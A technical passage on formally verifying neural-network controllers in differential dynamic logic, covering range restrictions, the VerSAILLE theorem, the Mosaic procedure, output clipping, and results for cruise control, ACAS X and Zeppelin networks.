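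The second proof doesn't depend on the content of ψ or on how the controller works. It applies to any claim about all runs, including a comfort limit on the acceleration, and to any test anywhere in the program. It also applies to two range formulas of different widths. For example, a contract for gaps up to 200 metres implies the contract for gaps up to 100, because the narrower check removes every run that the wider one removes.

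### R as an assumption about the network's inputs

The second part of the lemma is the reason for adding the check at all. Teuber and colleagues state that R is an invariant of the restricted loop but do not spell out the proof, which is short. R holds at the start because the restricted contract requires it there. For a single pass,

```
[ctrl; plant; ?(R)] R    is the same as    [ctrl; plant] (R → R)
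```

and R → R is always true. The check guarantees R after every pass by removing all the runs in which R would be false.

R also has to appear in the condition on the starting states, because the first check comes only at the end of the first pass. Without R there, the loop could start with a gap of 5,000 metres, and the network would make its first decision outside the range.

R alone does not rule out collisions, but the loop preserves both I and R, so by induction on the number of passes, every state the restricted loop can reach satisfies I ∧ R. The network reads its inputs when the controller acts, at the start of a pass and immediately after the previous check. The theorem that links a network to a contract therefore has to consider only inputs that satisfy I ∧ R.

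In the cruise control example, the range check removes the state with the thousand-kilometre gap that made the unrestricted proof so hard. That state satisfies I but not R, so the network's command there no longer matters. Each formula rules out states that the other allows. R allows closing speeds of up to 200, but at a gap of at most 100 metres, I allows only those below about 141. A verifier therefore has to search a region smaller than the box.

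ModelPlex derives the controller monitor from ctrl alone, so adding the range check to the plant model does not change the monitor. Adding the check to the controller instead would require ModelPlex to derive a new monitor.

Bounds on the command need more care than bounds on the gap or the speed. The acceleration a stays constant while the plant runs, so the check at the end of the pass applies to the command that the controller chose at the beginning. This doesn't affect the envelope, which permits only accelerations between −B and A. But if a network replaces the envelope and commands an acceleration of 500, the check discards the run instead of counting it as a violation. The proof then assumes that the network's output is within the bounds, and clipping or some other mechanism has to ensure that it is. The specification that Teuber and colleagues derive for their cruise control network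 lists −B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A among its assumptions.

### What does not carry over

Claims about all runs remain true when runs are removed, but claims that some run exists, written `⟨α⟩φ` in dL, can become false. In the original cruise control model, a car that starts 20 metres behind another can fall back to a gap of 150 metres, so the formula `⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ p ≥ 150` is true. It is false in the restricted model because no run with a gap above 100 metres passes the check.

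Claims that the system reaches a goal, or even that it keeps running, fail for the same reason. Suppose the controller always brakes fully, starting from a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of zero. The model contains only relative speed, so the gap keeps growing. It is 20 + 50t² metres after t seconds and passes 100 metres after about 1.26 seconds. The original loop has runs of any duration from this state, but the restricted loop has none longer than about 1.26 seconds. The restricted contract is still valid for unlimited time in the sense that it sets no limit on the number of passes, but the lemma does not show whether long runs exist.

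Existence claims carry over in the opposite direction, from the restricted loop to the original. If the restricted loop has a run that reaches a goal, the original loop has the same run. A statement that combines both kinds of claim, such as "from every state the loop reaches, the car can still fall back to 150 metres", might not carry over in either direction.

The implication between the contracts also runs only one way, since a restricted contract can be valid when the original is not. Suppose a designer replaces the starting condition 2Bp > c² with the simpler p > 0 ∧ p > c, and uses a controller that always brakes fully. At B = 100, stopping from a closing speed c takes c²/200 metres. For closing speeds between 0 and 200, this is never more than c, so the simpler condition leaves enough room. At a closing speed of 300 and a gap of 301 metres, the condition is satisfied, but the car needs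 450 metres to stop and crashes.

With R limiting the closing speed to 200, the designer could prove the restricted contract directly, but the proof, though correct, would depend on that interval. Raising the limit to 300 later would require a new proof and a stricter starting condition. If the designer instead proves the contract without bounds and restricts it afterwards, new intervals require a new check of the network, but the proof about the physics stays the same.

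### Bounds that contain the safety condition

A range check can also make a contract trivially true. If R implies ψ, every run that violates ψ fails the check, so the restricted contract holds for any controller. For the cruise controller, this would happen if the lower bound on the gap were 0.01 metres. Every run that passed the check would end with a positive gap, even if the controller always accelerated.

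Teuber and colleagues chose a lower bound of 0, which narrowly avoids this. Their check discards every state with a negative gap, that is, every state after a collision, but keeps the state where the gap is exactly zero. If a car coasts from a gap of 10 metres at a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the gap reaches zero after half a second. The plant may stop at any moment, including this one. A run that stops there passes the check but fails p > 0, so the collision still violates the contract.

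Using the original proof avoids the problem, because that proof does not rely on the check. The check also does not affect the controller monitor, which still rejects commands that the envelope does not permit. Proving the restricted contract directly is dangerous, because a theorem prover may accept the contract without any argument about braking distances.

Moving the check to the start of the pass would be another remedy:

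```
φ  →  [(?(R); ctrl; plant)*] ψ
```

The controller still acts only on values within the range, but the model does not check whether the last pass ends within it. The final state must satisfy ψ even if it lies outside R, so a lower bound of 0.01 metres would no longer hide a crash. The invariant I also works for proving this version, because I → [ctrl; plant]I implies the weaker I → (R → [ctrl; plant]I). However, R is no longer an invariant, because a pass may end outside it.

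### Excursions between decisions

A check at the end of the pass tests only the moment when the motion stops, so a value can leave its interval and return unnoticed. Suppose the gap is 99.9 metres and growing at 5 metres per second (c = −5), and the controller chooses the maximum acceleration of 100. The monitor permits this. The gap rises to 100.025 metres after 0.05 seconds, then shrinks back to 99.9 after 0.1 seconds. If the next decision comes then, the run passes the check even though the gap exceeded its limit for part of the period.

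This makes no difference to the network, because it reads the gap only when it makes a decision. But it matters if the differential equation is reliable only within the range. For example, an engineer who has measured a car's braking only up to a certain speed may not want to rely on a motion that briefly exceeds that speed.

A domain constraint rules out such excursions. It places R inside the differential equation:

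```
{p' = −c, c' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ R}
```

In Prebet and Platzer's semantics, the domain must be true from the start of the motion to its end. In the example, the motion has to stop after about 0.028 seconds, when the gap reaches exactly 100 metres. The controller may then choose a new acceleration, but the gap is still growing at 2.2 metres per second, and no finite acceleration can reverse that instantly, so any further motion would leave the domain. The loop can continue to run, but only with motions of zero duration, so time in the model does not advance.

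Every run of the model with the domain constraint is also a run of the model with the test, since R is true at the end of every motion that stays within R. The model with the test also has runs that leave R during a motion and return before it ends. A safety proof for the model with the test is therefore the stronger guarantee and implies safety for the model with the domain constraint. The original contract implies both.

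Neither the test nor the domain constraint describes a mechanism that keeps a real gap below 100 metres. A real car in this state would keep falling back.

Domain constraints can still be useful in a proof when a second argument justifies them. Prebet and Platzer give the example of a car that has to stop before a wall. One model uses a domain constraint to guarantee that the controller acts before a critical event. They note that such models are easier to verify but less realistic, because a real controller checks the situation only from time to time. In a second model, the controller runs at least every T seconds. If the second model refines the first, it inherits the safety proof. For a range, the corresponding step would be to prove that the controller's own commands keep the values inside R.

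### Saturation in the highway model

Some limits are real features of the system. A car that brakes to a standstill does not start to reverse, but under the equation v' = a with a negative a, the speed keeps falling past zero. A model can correct this with saturation, which changes the motion when a value reaches its limit.

The highway model of Prebet and colleagues does this for two cars on a single lane, the controlled car and one other. The speed of each car lies between 0 and a maximum V. For one of the cars, leaving out the other, the plant is essentially:

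```
if (v = 0 ∧ a < 0) ∨ (v = V ∧ a > 0)  then a := 0;
{x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ tₑ + T ∧ 0 ≤ v ≤ V}
```

Here tₑ is the time at which the controlled car last made a decision. The first line sets the acceleration to zero if the car is braking at a standstill or accelerating at its maximum speed. In this model, the domain constraint in the second line interrupts the motion when the speed reaches a limit. The loop then begins another pass, the first line sets the acceleration to zero, and the motion continues at constant speed.

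A real car stops reversing on its own, so this correction must be possible without a new decision by the controller. The model therefore lets a pass skip the controlled car's controller if less than T seconds have gone by since that controller's last decision. The change reaches the controller only at its next decision.

An example shows how the three ways of stating a bound differ. Suppose a car travelling at 2 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and its controller makes the next decision after one second. The car stops after 0.4 seconds, having moved 0.4 metres. But without any bound, the equations give a speed of −3 metres per second after one second and a position half a metre behind the starting point.

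| Bound on the speed | What the model does with this run | What the bound amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Test after the plant | discards it, because the speed is negative when the check comes | an assumption |
| Domain constraint alone | stops the motion and the clock at 0.4 seconds | an assumption |
| Saturation | keeps the car standing at 0.4 metres until the next decision | a description of the car |

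The lower limit on the speed holds for the real car in all three cases. But with the test or the domain constraint alone, the model contains no run in which the car stands still with its brakes on for the remaining 0.6 seconds, so a proof for either of those models would not cover this ordinary situation.

Saturation also makes the safety argument possible. If the car ahead could reverse without limit, no following distance would be large enough. Because it stops and stays stopped, Prebet and colleagues can calculate its stopping point. Braking from speed v₀ at its maximum rate b, the car ahead stops after v₀²/(2b) metres. The controlled car is safe if its stopping point is more than one car length short of that.

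The upper limit V serves the same purpose when the other car is behind. A following car that could accelerate forever would eventually hit any car in front of it. To an observer moving at speed V, a car that accelerates up to V looks like a car that brakes to a standstill. Prebet and colleagues use this change of viewpoint to apply the same reasoning to both cases.

Lemma 20 does not cover adding saturation to a model. Saturation introduces new motions, such as the car standing at 0.4 metres after one second. A claim that holds for every run of the original model may fail for the new ones, so the contract needs a new proof. For the highway model, KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to check the proof when the controlled car is behind and about 16 seconds when it is ahead. People still had to write the model, find the invariants and guide the prover.

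Some bounds cannot be modelled as saturations. No force holds the distance between two cars at 100 metres, so a model that froze the gap there would be wrong. For the gap, an engineer can use only a test or a domain constraint. Whether the limit V on speed can be a saturation depends on what it represents. If V is a top speed that the engine or a limiter enforces, setting the acceleration to zero at V describes the car correctly. If V is the legal speed limit, this assumes that every driver obeys the law. In the specification behind the highway model, V is a property of the cars.

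Even a physically justified saturation may not match the system in use. Prebet and colleagues tested their results in the case study's simulator, which occasionally produced speeds outside the interval from 0 to V. One of their safeguards restricts the network to permitted actions, but only while the current state satisfies the invariant, which includes the speed limits. These speeds would have switched the safeguard off, so the researchers had to change the speed bounds in its check.

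## Checking the restricted claim on a concrete network

The restricted contract is still about the control envelope and does not refer to a trained network. Teuber and colleagues connect the envelope to a network with VerSAILLE (Verifiably Safe AI via Logically Linked Envelopes). This method reduces the safety of the whole loop to a network query, a check of whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output.

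### The VerSAILLE theorem

Let g be the network, x its input and M the controller monitor. With the loop invariant I and the range formula R, the query is:

```
Is there an input x with   I(x) ∧ R(x) ∧ ¬M(x, g(x)) ?
```

If a sound verifier finds no such input, the network can take the envelope's place in the restricted contract:

```
φ ∧ R  →  [(g; (plant; ?(R)))*] ψ
```

Teuber and colleagues prove this for any valid contract and any of its invariants. The version with R follows because, by the range restriction lemma, the restricted contract is valid and R is one of its invariants. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on a drug delivery system, likewise states that the guarantee holds for unlimited time for every network that meets the specification.

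A verifier is sound if it never returns "no" when such an input exists. The theorem assumes soundness, but *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* warns that many existing tools contain floating-point errors that can make them declare an unsafe network safe.

The theorem covers sigmoid, tanh and softmax functions as well as ReLU networks, because the derivatives of these three functions are polynomials in functions of the same family. For example, the derivative of the sigmoid σ is σ(1 − σ).

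### Why the network inherits the contract

A network is a function, while a dL contract is about programs, so the proof begins by writing the network as a program. Let κ(x, a⁺) be a formula that is true exactly when a⁺ = g(x). For one ReLU unit with weighted sum z and output y, the formula is (z ≥ 0 ∧ y = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ y = 0), and joining such formulas gives κ for the whole network. Teuber and colleagues then define a program that they call the network's nondeterministic mirror:

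```
a⁺ := *;  ?(κ(x, a⁺));  a := a⁺
```

The program picks an arbitrary number, keeps the run only if that number is the network's output, and assigns it to a. This test is harmless, unlike the range check, because the network has an output for every input, so one run always remains.

The rest of the proof shows, by induction on the number of passes, that the envelope's loop can reach every state that the network's loop can reach. Both loops start in the same state, so the claim holds before the first pass. Suppose it holds after n passes. The current state then satisfies I ∧ R, because every state that the envelope's restricted loop can reach does. The verifier found no input in I ∧ R at which the network violates the monitor's condition, so the monitor accepts the network's next command. A correct monitor accepts only commands that the envelope can produce, so the envelope can produce this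 one. The plant and the range check are identical in both loops, so the claim holds after n + 1 passes. The contract guarantees ψ in every state that the envelope's loop can reach, and therefore in every state that the network's loop can reach.

The argument requires nothing of the differential equation except that it is the same in both loops, so an open-loop tool is enough. Any other formula that is true in all reachable states can replace the invariant in the proof, and a tighter formula leaves the verifier fewer inputs to check.

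The theorem holds in only one direction. If the verifier finds an input, the network has failed the query but may still be safe. The loop may never reach that state with this network in control, or the envelope may exclude a harmless command.

### The cruise control query

For the cruise controller, with A = B = 100 and T = 0.1, the verifier looks for a gap p, a closing speed c and an output a⁺ = g(p, c) that satisfy all of the following:

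```
0 ≤ p ≤ 100  ∧  −200 ≤ c ≤ 200              range of the inputs
−100 ≤ a⁺ ≤ 100                             range of the output
p > 0  ∧  200p ≥ c²                         loop invariant
¬( a⁺ = −100  ∨  (a⁺ = 0 ∧ E₀)  ∨  E₁ )     the monitor rejects a⁺
```

E₀ and E₁ are the conditions from the envelope, with a⁺ in place of a. The monitor rejects an output of −60 at a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 60. This case satisfies all four lines and is a counterexample.

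The bound of 200 on the closing speed does not affect the answer, because the invariant already limits the speed to √20,000, or about 141.4, at gaps of up to 100 metres. The states the verifier has to cover make up about 47% of the box, and would make up two thirds if the speed bound were lowered to 141.4.

Teuber and colleagues print the query with the opposite signs for speed and acceleration. Their formula is also stricter than the monitor in one respect. It rejects every acceleration towards the car ahead while the gap is closing, even at a gap of 90 metres and a closing speed of 1, where the envelope permits gentle acceleration. A network that passes the printed query therefore also satisfies the monitor, but one that fails it may not have done anything dangerous.

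### Outputs beyond the actuator range

The second line of the query does not come from the theorem. I and R describe the state before the decision, and neither includes the new acceleration, a⁺. Because the published query assumes −100 ≤ a⁺ ≤ 100, an output outside that range cannot be a counterexample in any state.

This is legitimate within the model, because a command such as 500 is still in force at the range check, which discards the run. No pass with such a command completes, so the induction does not need to cover such passes.

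The resulting guarantee may cover very little. A network that outputs 500 for every input passes the query, since no input satisfies the second line. The restricted contract is also true of this network, because no run gets beyond the starting state. On a real car, the actuator cannot deliver 500, so it delivers its maximum of 100, and the car accelerates until it hits the one in front. The range check would not discard this motion, because 100 lies within R. The proof still does not cover it, because the car clips the output of g and the program in the proof does not.

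Outputs above the range are more dangerous than outputs below it. An actuator that clips turns an output of −130 into full braking, which the envelope always permits, but turns an output of 130 into full acceleration, which the envelope permits only if there is enough room.

An engineer could try to justify the assumption with a second query that checks whether any input in I ∧ R makes the network's output leave [−100, 100]. If none does, the second line excludes nothing. But a trained network is very unlikely to pass both queries. On the edge of the invariant, where 200p = c² and the gap is closing, the monitor accepts only full braking, and close to the edge it accepts only commands close to −100. Since the network's output varies continuously, it has to be −100 or lower along the entire edge, up to a closing speed of 141.4. To pass the second query as well, it would have to be exactly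 −100 there. Nothing in ordinary training would make the output exactly constant at that value, so a network that brakes hard enough near the edge will almost certainly go below −100 and depend on the actuator to clip its output.

### Clipping inside the verified network

The remedy is to verify the function that the car actually runs, including the clipping. For a lower limit l and an upper limit u, two ReLU units are enough:

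```
clip(y)  =  l + ReLU(y − l) − ReLU(y − u)
```

When y is below l, both units output zero and the result is l. Between the limits, only the first unit is active, and the result is l + (y − l) = y. Above u, both are active, and the result is l + (y − l) − (y − u) = u. With limits of −100 and 100, an output of 130 becomes −100 + 230 − 30 = 100, and an output of −130 becomes −100.

The network with this extra layer is still a ReLU network, so the same tools can verify it. Its output always lies within the range, so the second line of the query is true for every input and every output is checked. The network that always outputs 500 now outputs 100 and fails the check. A network that overshoots while braking now outputs exactly −100 near the edge of the invariant, as the monitor requires.

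If the actuator already clips its input, the engineer needs to add the extra layer only to the copy given to the verifier. The layer's limits must match the actuator's. If the brakes deliver no more than 80, a command of −100 has less effect than the proof assumes. Clipping at −80 in the verified copy will not fix this, because the constant B in the contract is wrong.

The engineer can also change the query instead of the network. With the signs used here, the printed formula of Teuber and colleagues always accepts an output of −100 or less, but its assumption about the range rules out anything below −100. Without that assumption, the formula would accept overshooting in the braking direction and reject every output above 100. This would be correct for an actuator that clips, though slightly too strict, because full acceleration is sometimes permitted. However, the verification method described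 below requires finite bounds on the output, so the engineer would have to replace the assumption with a wider interval that the network provably never leaves.

A controller that chooses from a short list of actions does not have this problem. In the highway study by Prebet and colleagues, the network outputs three numbers, and ordinary software brakes, holds the speed or accelerates depending on which is largest. Only the order of the numbers matters, so none of them can be out of range. The proof instead relies on the explicit assumption that the software translates the choice correctly.

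They also needed such assumptions to remove variables from the query. Their invariant and monitor include accelerations and clock readings that the network does not receive, so the original query has to hold for all values of these variables. Under the stated assumptions about the software, they proved in KeYmaera X that a simpler formula without the extra variables is equivalent. The full query also describes how the software scales the network's inputs, because the physical formulas use metres and seconds while the network takes normalised numbers.

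### Networks with built-in output limits

Some networks respect output limits by construction. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, add a final layer without trainable parameters that keeps the output inside a given region for any weights. If the region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, with corners v₁ to vₘ, the output is a weighted average of the corners. A softmax function computes the weights from the previous layer's scores, so they are positive and add up to 1. For an interval, this reduces to

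```
output  =  σ₁·l + σ₂·u,     σ₁ + σ₂ = 1
```

One of their applications is a controller that follows another vehicle.

Such a network would fail the cruise control query with the fixed interval [−100, 100]. A softmax weight never reaches 1, and the scores are bounded on a bounded box of inputs, so the output stays at least some fixed distance above −100. The monitor rejects this output when the state is close enough to the edge of the invariant. Clipping avoids this problem because it can reach both ends of the interval exactly.

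Brosowsky and colleagues also let the region change from one input to the next. An engineer could supply the interval of accelerations that the monitor permits in the current state, which shrinks towards −100 near the edge, and the network could then never choose a forbidden acceleration. Safety would depend on whatever computes the interval. Brosowsky and colleagues leave that to an external source, which may be a human expert, a set of rules or a second neural network, though a second network would need its own safety proof.

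### Linear bounds that hold only within R

Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints, but the cruise control query contains c² in the invariant and (c + a⁺T)² in the monitor. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed Mosaic, a procedure that answers polynomial queries using a linear verifier. It first uses R to enclose every nonlinear term between straight lines.

The invariant requires a gap of at least c²/(2B), which is c²/200 for B = 100. Suppose that c lies between 0 and 100, and divide this interval at 50. On each half, the chord between the two endpoints of the curve lies above it, and the tangent at the midpoint lies below it:

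| Closing speed | Line below c²/200 | Line above c²/200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 0.25c − 3.125 | 0.25c |
| 50 to 100 | 0.75c − 28.125 | 0.75c − 25 |

At a closing speed of 60, the exact requirement is 18 metres, and the lines bound it between 16.875 and 20 metres. A gap of 20 metres or more therefore satisfies this part of the invariant, and a gap below 16.875 metres violates it. The lines do not determine whether a gap between these values satisfies it. This undecided range is 3.125 metres wide, and dividing the interval into more pieces narrows it.

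Teuber and colleagues' own illustration uses constants in place of the chords. A gap of 12.5 metres is enough for any closing speed up to 50, and a gap of 50 metres is enough for any speed from 50 to 100. This is simpler but much coarser. Just above a closing speed of 50, it requires a gap of 50 metres when about 12.5 would be enough.

The upper lines are chords, which require a finite interval and are valid only within it. At a closing speed of 120, the second chord gives 65 metres, but the invariant requires 72. A verifier that relied on the chord there would wrongly accept a gap of 70 metres as inside the invariant. The lower lines remain valid everywhere because the curve bends upwards and never crosses its tangents.

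The speed bound of 200 can therefore affect the computation even though it excludes no state. A single chord over an interval of width w lies up to w²/(8B) above the curve. This maximum gap is 50 metres for speeds from 0 to 200 and 25 metres for speeds from 0 to 141.4. Lowering the bound to 142 roughly halves the gap and still excludes no state.

The term (c + a⁺T)² needs the same treatment, and its lines exist only if a⁺ has finite bounds. Mosaic therefore requires ranges for the network's outputs as well as its inputs, and the second line of the cruise control query provides the output range. If the network has a clipping layer, that layer guarantees the range, so it doesn't have to be assumed.

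Mosaic adds the lines to the query without removing the exact conditions. For closing speeds between 50 and 100, for example, it adds the implications

```
p ≥ 0.75c − 25   →   p ≥ c²/200   →   p ≥ 0.75c − 28.125
```

Within R these are always true, so the enlarged query has exactly the same counterexamples as the original.

### Dividing the query

A linear verifier typically accepts one input region with flat sides and a list of forbidden output regions. The cruise control query mixes "and" and "or" conditions, and different inputs have different forbidden outputs. The obvious way to convert it is to list every combination of conditions that could make the query true. Teuber and colleagues count about 2,400 combinations that are possible by logic alone. Only 86 remain after removing those that contradict arithmetic, for example by requiring a closing speed both below 50 and above 60.

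Many of these 86 combinations share an input region, so checking them one at a time would still make the verifier repeat the most computationally demanding step, working out which outputs the network can produce on that region, for each forbidden output. Mosaic instead groups the combinations by input region. A logic solver finds a consistent set of linear input conditions, then keeps that set fixed while it collects all the forbidden outputs that go with it. For the cruise controller, this gives 20 linear queries, each with up to ten forbidden output regions. The input regions do not overlap, so the verifier never analyses the same input twice.

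The saving grows with the complexity of the query. For one query about an aircraft collision avoidance network, Teuber and colleagues count 39 trillion logically possible combinations, which Mosaic reduces to about 19,000 linear queries.

### Removing false counterexamples

The linear verifier receives only the linear conditions, so it searches a slightly larger set than the original query describes. If it finds no counterexample, the network has passed, but any counterexample it does find may be false because it may lie outside the original set.

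Suppose the verifier reports a gap of 17.5 metres at a closing speed of 60, where the network outputs −50. The state lies in the undecided strip between 16.875 and 20 metres. The exact requirement is 18 metres, so the state is outside the invariant, and the network's output there does not matter. But discarding this one point does not show that the network is safe, since a genuine counterexample could lie right next to it.

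Mosaic therefore examines the network's whole linear region ι around the reported point. In this region, the network computes an affine function ω (a matrix times the input plus a constant). An arithmetic solver can then decide whether any state in ι, with the output ω(p, c), satisfies the original query with its exact polynomial conditions. This is possible because ω replaces the network, leaving only p and c as unknowns, however large the network is.

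If ι contains gaps from 17.7 to 17.9 metres and closing speeds from 60 to 61, the solver finds that 200p is at most 3,580 and c² is at least 3,600, so no state in the region satisfies the invariant and Mosaic discards the whole region. If the gaps in ι extend to 19 metres and the network outputs −50 throughout, the solver finds a genuine counterexample, such as a gap of 18.5 metres and a closing speed of 60, where the monitor accepts only braking harder than about 91.

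To get a complete answer, Mosaic has to find every region that contains a reported counterexample. Some verifiers can list these regions directly. With others, Mosaic can repeat the query, each time excluding the regions it has already examined, until the verifier finds nothing more. This process ends because a ReLU network has finitely many regions. If the network fails, the result describes everywhere it fails, which developers can use for retraining.

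### Completeness within R, and its cost

Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks. It returns "unsafe" exactly when, for some input z, both z and g(z) lie within R and together satisfy the query. It never returns "unknown", whereas tools that rely only on approximation have to when they cannot rule out a false counterexample.

The condition applies to both the input and the output. For the network that always outputs 500, Mosaic returns "safe", which is correct under the theorem. With the clipping layer, the output condition is always met, so only the input restriction remains. The verdict then covers every state in the box that satisfies the invariant, but not a gap of 101 metres.

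In the worst case, the cost is enormous. For a query with M elementary conditions and a network with N ReLU units and I inputs (here I is a number, not the invariant), Teuber and colleagues give these upper bounds on the running time:

```
Mosaic:                                   2^(M + N + 2^I)
the whole network in one formula:         2^(M + 2^(N + I))
```

The second line bounds the computation needed when a general procedure for real arithmetic handles the network and the polynomial conditions together. That computation grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The smaller cruise control network has two inputs and two layers of 64 units, so N is 128. Mosaic's exponent is then M + 132, while the exponent in the second line is M + 2¹³⁰, where 2¹³⁰ has 40 digits.

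Each additional unit can double Mosaic's worst-case running time, so the two units of a clipping layer can multiply it by four. Additional inputs increase it more, since 2^I is 4 for two inputs and 1,024 for ten. Actual running times are far lower than these bounds because most units stay either on or off throughout a given input region.

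## What has been proved within value ranges

Reported running times for such queries range from 47 seconds to about five and a half hours, far below the theoretical limits. Most of the networks failed, and those that passed did so for particular intervals. In one study, counterexamples reappeared when the scenario was slightly wider.

### Cruise control

Teuber and colleagues trained two cruise control networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and adjusts the network towards those that earn more reward. The larger network has four layers of 64 ReLU units. The query covered gaps from 0 to 100 and closing speeds from −200 to 200.

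The larger network failed, giving unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs. The researchers looked for crashes by starting simulations in the counterexample regions that Mosaic listed. In one simulation, the car crashed after a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. The controller monitor accepts any braking harder than about 21.6 in that state, so less than a quarter of the available braking power would have kept the car inside the invariant.

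The researchers then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the simulated runs inside the counterexample regions. After two rounds, the network was safe except at gaps of 0 to 0.08 metres and closing speeds of −0.1 to 2 (relative speeds of −2 to 0.1 in the researchers' sign convention). This exception makes up about 0.0004% of the box.

The exception is small, but it matters for the proof because part of it lies inside the invariant. A car that starts far away can therefore still end up there, and the network's next command may cause a crash. The induction over passes works only if something else controls the car in that region. Teuber and colleagues propose a fallback controller that brakes fully. The guarantee for unlimited time then applies to the network and the fallback controller together.

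With the coarsest linear bounds, the query took 87 seconds for the larger network and 124 seconds for the retrained one. Finer bounds did not reliably reduce the time. For the larger network, the next finer setting took 300 seconds and the one after that took 139. Without linear bounds, the query took 228 seconds because the tool had to discard 5,658 regions with false counterexamples instead of 1,889.

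General-purpose solvers could not settle the same question. The researchers gave six of them the network and the polynomial conditions as a single formula. Mathematica ran out of memory, three did not finish within 12 hours, and the other two returned "unknown".

### The comparison with closed-loop tools

Teuber and colleagues also ran four closed-loop tools on the cruise control problem, trying several configurations of each on only a tiny part of the state space. N³V is their own implementation of Mosaic.

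| Tool | Configurations | Share of states | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | 0.009% | safe for 0.1 seconds, after 711 seconds |
| JuliaReach | 4 | 0.009% | unknown |
| CORA | 10 | 0.009% | unknown |
| POLAR | 12 | 0.009% | unknown |
| N³V | 1 | 100% | safe for unlimited time, after 124 seconds |

If NNV's running time grew in proportion to the number of states, covering all of them would take about three months.

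The last row needs some correction. According to the accompanying text, the closed-loop tools analysed the larger network, but that network is unsafe, and 124 seconds is the time for the retrained one. The 100% figure also leaves out the small region where the retrained network may still fail. These errors barely change the size of the difference.

A more serious objection is that the tools solve different problems. N³V relies on a finished proof of the contract, so its 124 seconds include no work on the physics. NNV computes the car's motion itself and needs no invariant, so an engineer could apply it to a system for which no proof exists. The example also favours N³V because it has only two state variables and a simple, exactly known invariant. N³V's developers chose the configurations of the rival tools themselves.

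The time limit of 0.1 seconds is long enough for a proof by induction, which only needs to cover one control period. Teuber and colleagues tried to prove with NNV that no run leaves the invariant. The tool accepts only sets with flat sides, but the invariant has a curved edge. A slightly larger set would include states from which no controller can avoid a crash, so they used a smaller set that left out speeds close to the edge.

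NNV "verified" the retrained network for gaps between 2 and 3, with a margin of 5 on the speed. It also verified the original network, which has known counterexamples. The margin had removed the states where that network was most likely to fail. This experiment is better evidence than the table because it shows a reason for the difference. The dangerous states lie along a curved edge, and a tool that can't represent the edge has trouble checking them.

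Closed-loop tools have improved since then. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that treats the whole run as one graph, with a copy of the network and the plant for every time step. It computes linear bounds through this graph and, where they are too loose, splits either a ReLU unit or part of the range over which it approximates the plant. The graph preserves the relations between successive states, which earlier tools often lost when they analysed the network and the plant separately.

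Akinwande and colleagues report significant improvements over earlier tools, but write that the best existing solvers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous systems. CLIPPER's verdict still covers only a fixed number of steps, and the tool does not check for forbidden states between steps. But it can prove that every run reaches a goal, which a safety contract in dL does not show. An engineer might therefore use CLIPPER to prove that an aircraft reaches its approach path within a minute, and a dL contract to prove that it never collides.

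### Aircraft collision avoidance

The largest study by Teuber and colleagues concerns networks for ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. The system watches for an approaching aircraft, the intruder, and advises the pilot to climb or descend, or not to. It aims to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Other researchers had trained the networks, and Jeannin and colleagues had already proved a control envelope safe in dL.

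Each network has six layers of 45 ReLU units and chooses among nine advisories. Which network is in charge depends on the previous advisory. The study left out "clear of conflict", the message that no action is necessary, so eight networks remained. It covered these values:

```
height difference between the aircraft      −8,000 to 8,000 feet
vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft  −100 to 100 feet per second
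vertical speed of the intruder              0
time until the aircraft meet                6 to 40 seconds
```

For intruders in level flight, these are all the inputs that the networks can receive. Two networks passed.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Regions with counterexamples | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
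| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

The number of regions is a poor measure of danger because the regions differ in size. The count mainly reflects how finely a network divides its input space. Most of the time went into listing all the regions. Finding the first counterexample took between about two minutes and an hour and a half.

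In one counterexample, the system has advised the pilot to climb, and the network then switches the advisory to a descent. Six seconds later the aircraft come too close, although a different advisory would have prevented this.

Mosaic's exact check decided the verdict for "do not climb", where linear bounds alone produced false counterexamples.

The two positive verdicts hold only if the intruder flies level, with a vertical speed of zero. When the researchers allowed it to climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well. In one counterexample, the network told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more after the advisory "do not climb".

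Two safe networks are not enough to make the system safe. If the network for "do not climb" tells the pilot to descend, the network for "descend", which is unsafe, makes the next decision. A guarantee for a whole encounter requires every network that can take over during it to pass the query. It also requires an argument about "clear of conflict", since a network could issue this message in a dangerous situation and still pass.

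### Zeppelin steering

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. The safety proof came from earlier work that treated the wind as an opponent in a game. They translated the contract into dL and proved it there. After 1.4 million training steps, the network completed a 30,000-step evaluation without a crash.

The researchers expected the controller to be safe or nearly so, but the query for obstacles with a circumference of 40 found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space. A crash requires particular sequences of gusts. These sequences almost never occurred in the simulation, which drew turbulence uniformly at random, but the contract covers every sequence that the wind model permits.

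An evaluation of 30,000 steps without a crash is weak evidence of safety, even in ordinary wind. If the steps were independent, it would show with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about one in 10,000 steps.

In 4.1 hours, the tool mapped every region that might be unsafe and confirmed 72 of them with concrete counterexamples. The map misses no unsafe region, but it may include some safe ones because the researchers limited the exact check of each region to four seconds. How much the result matters in practice also depends on whether real wind can produce the worst sequences in the model.

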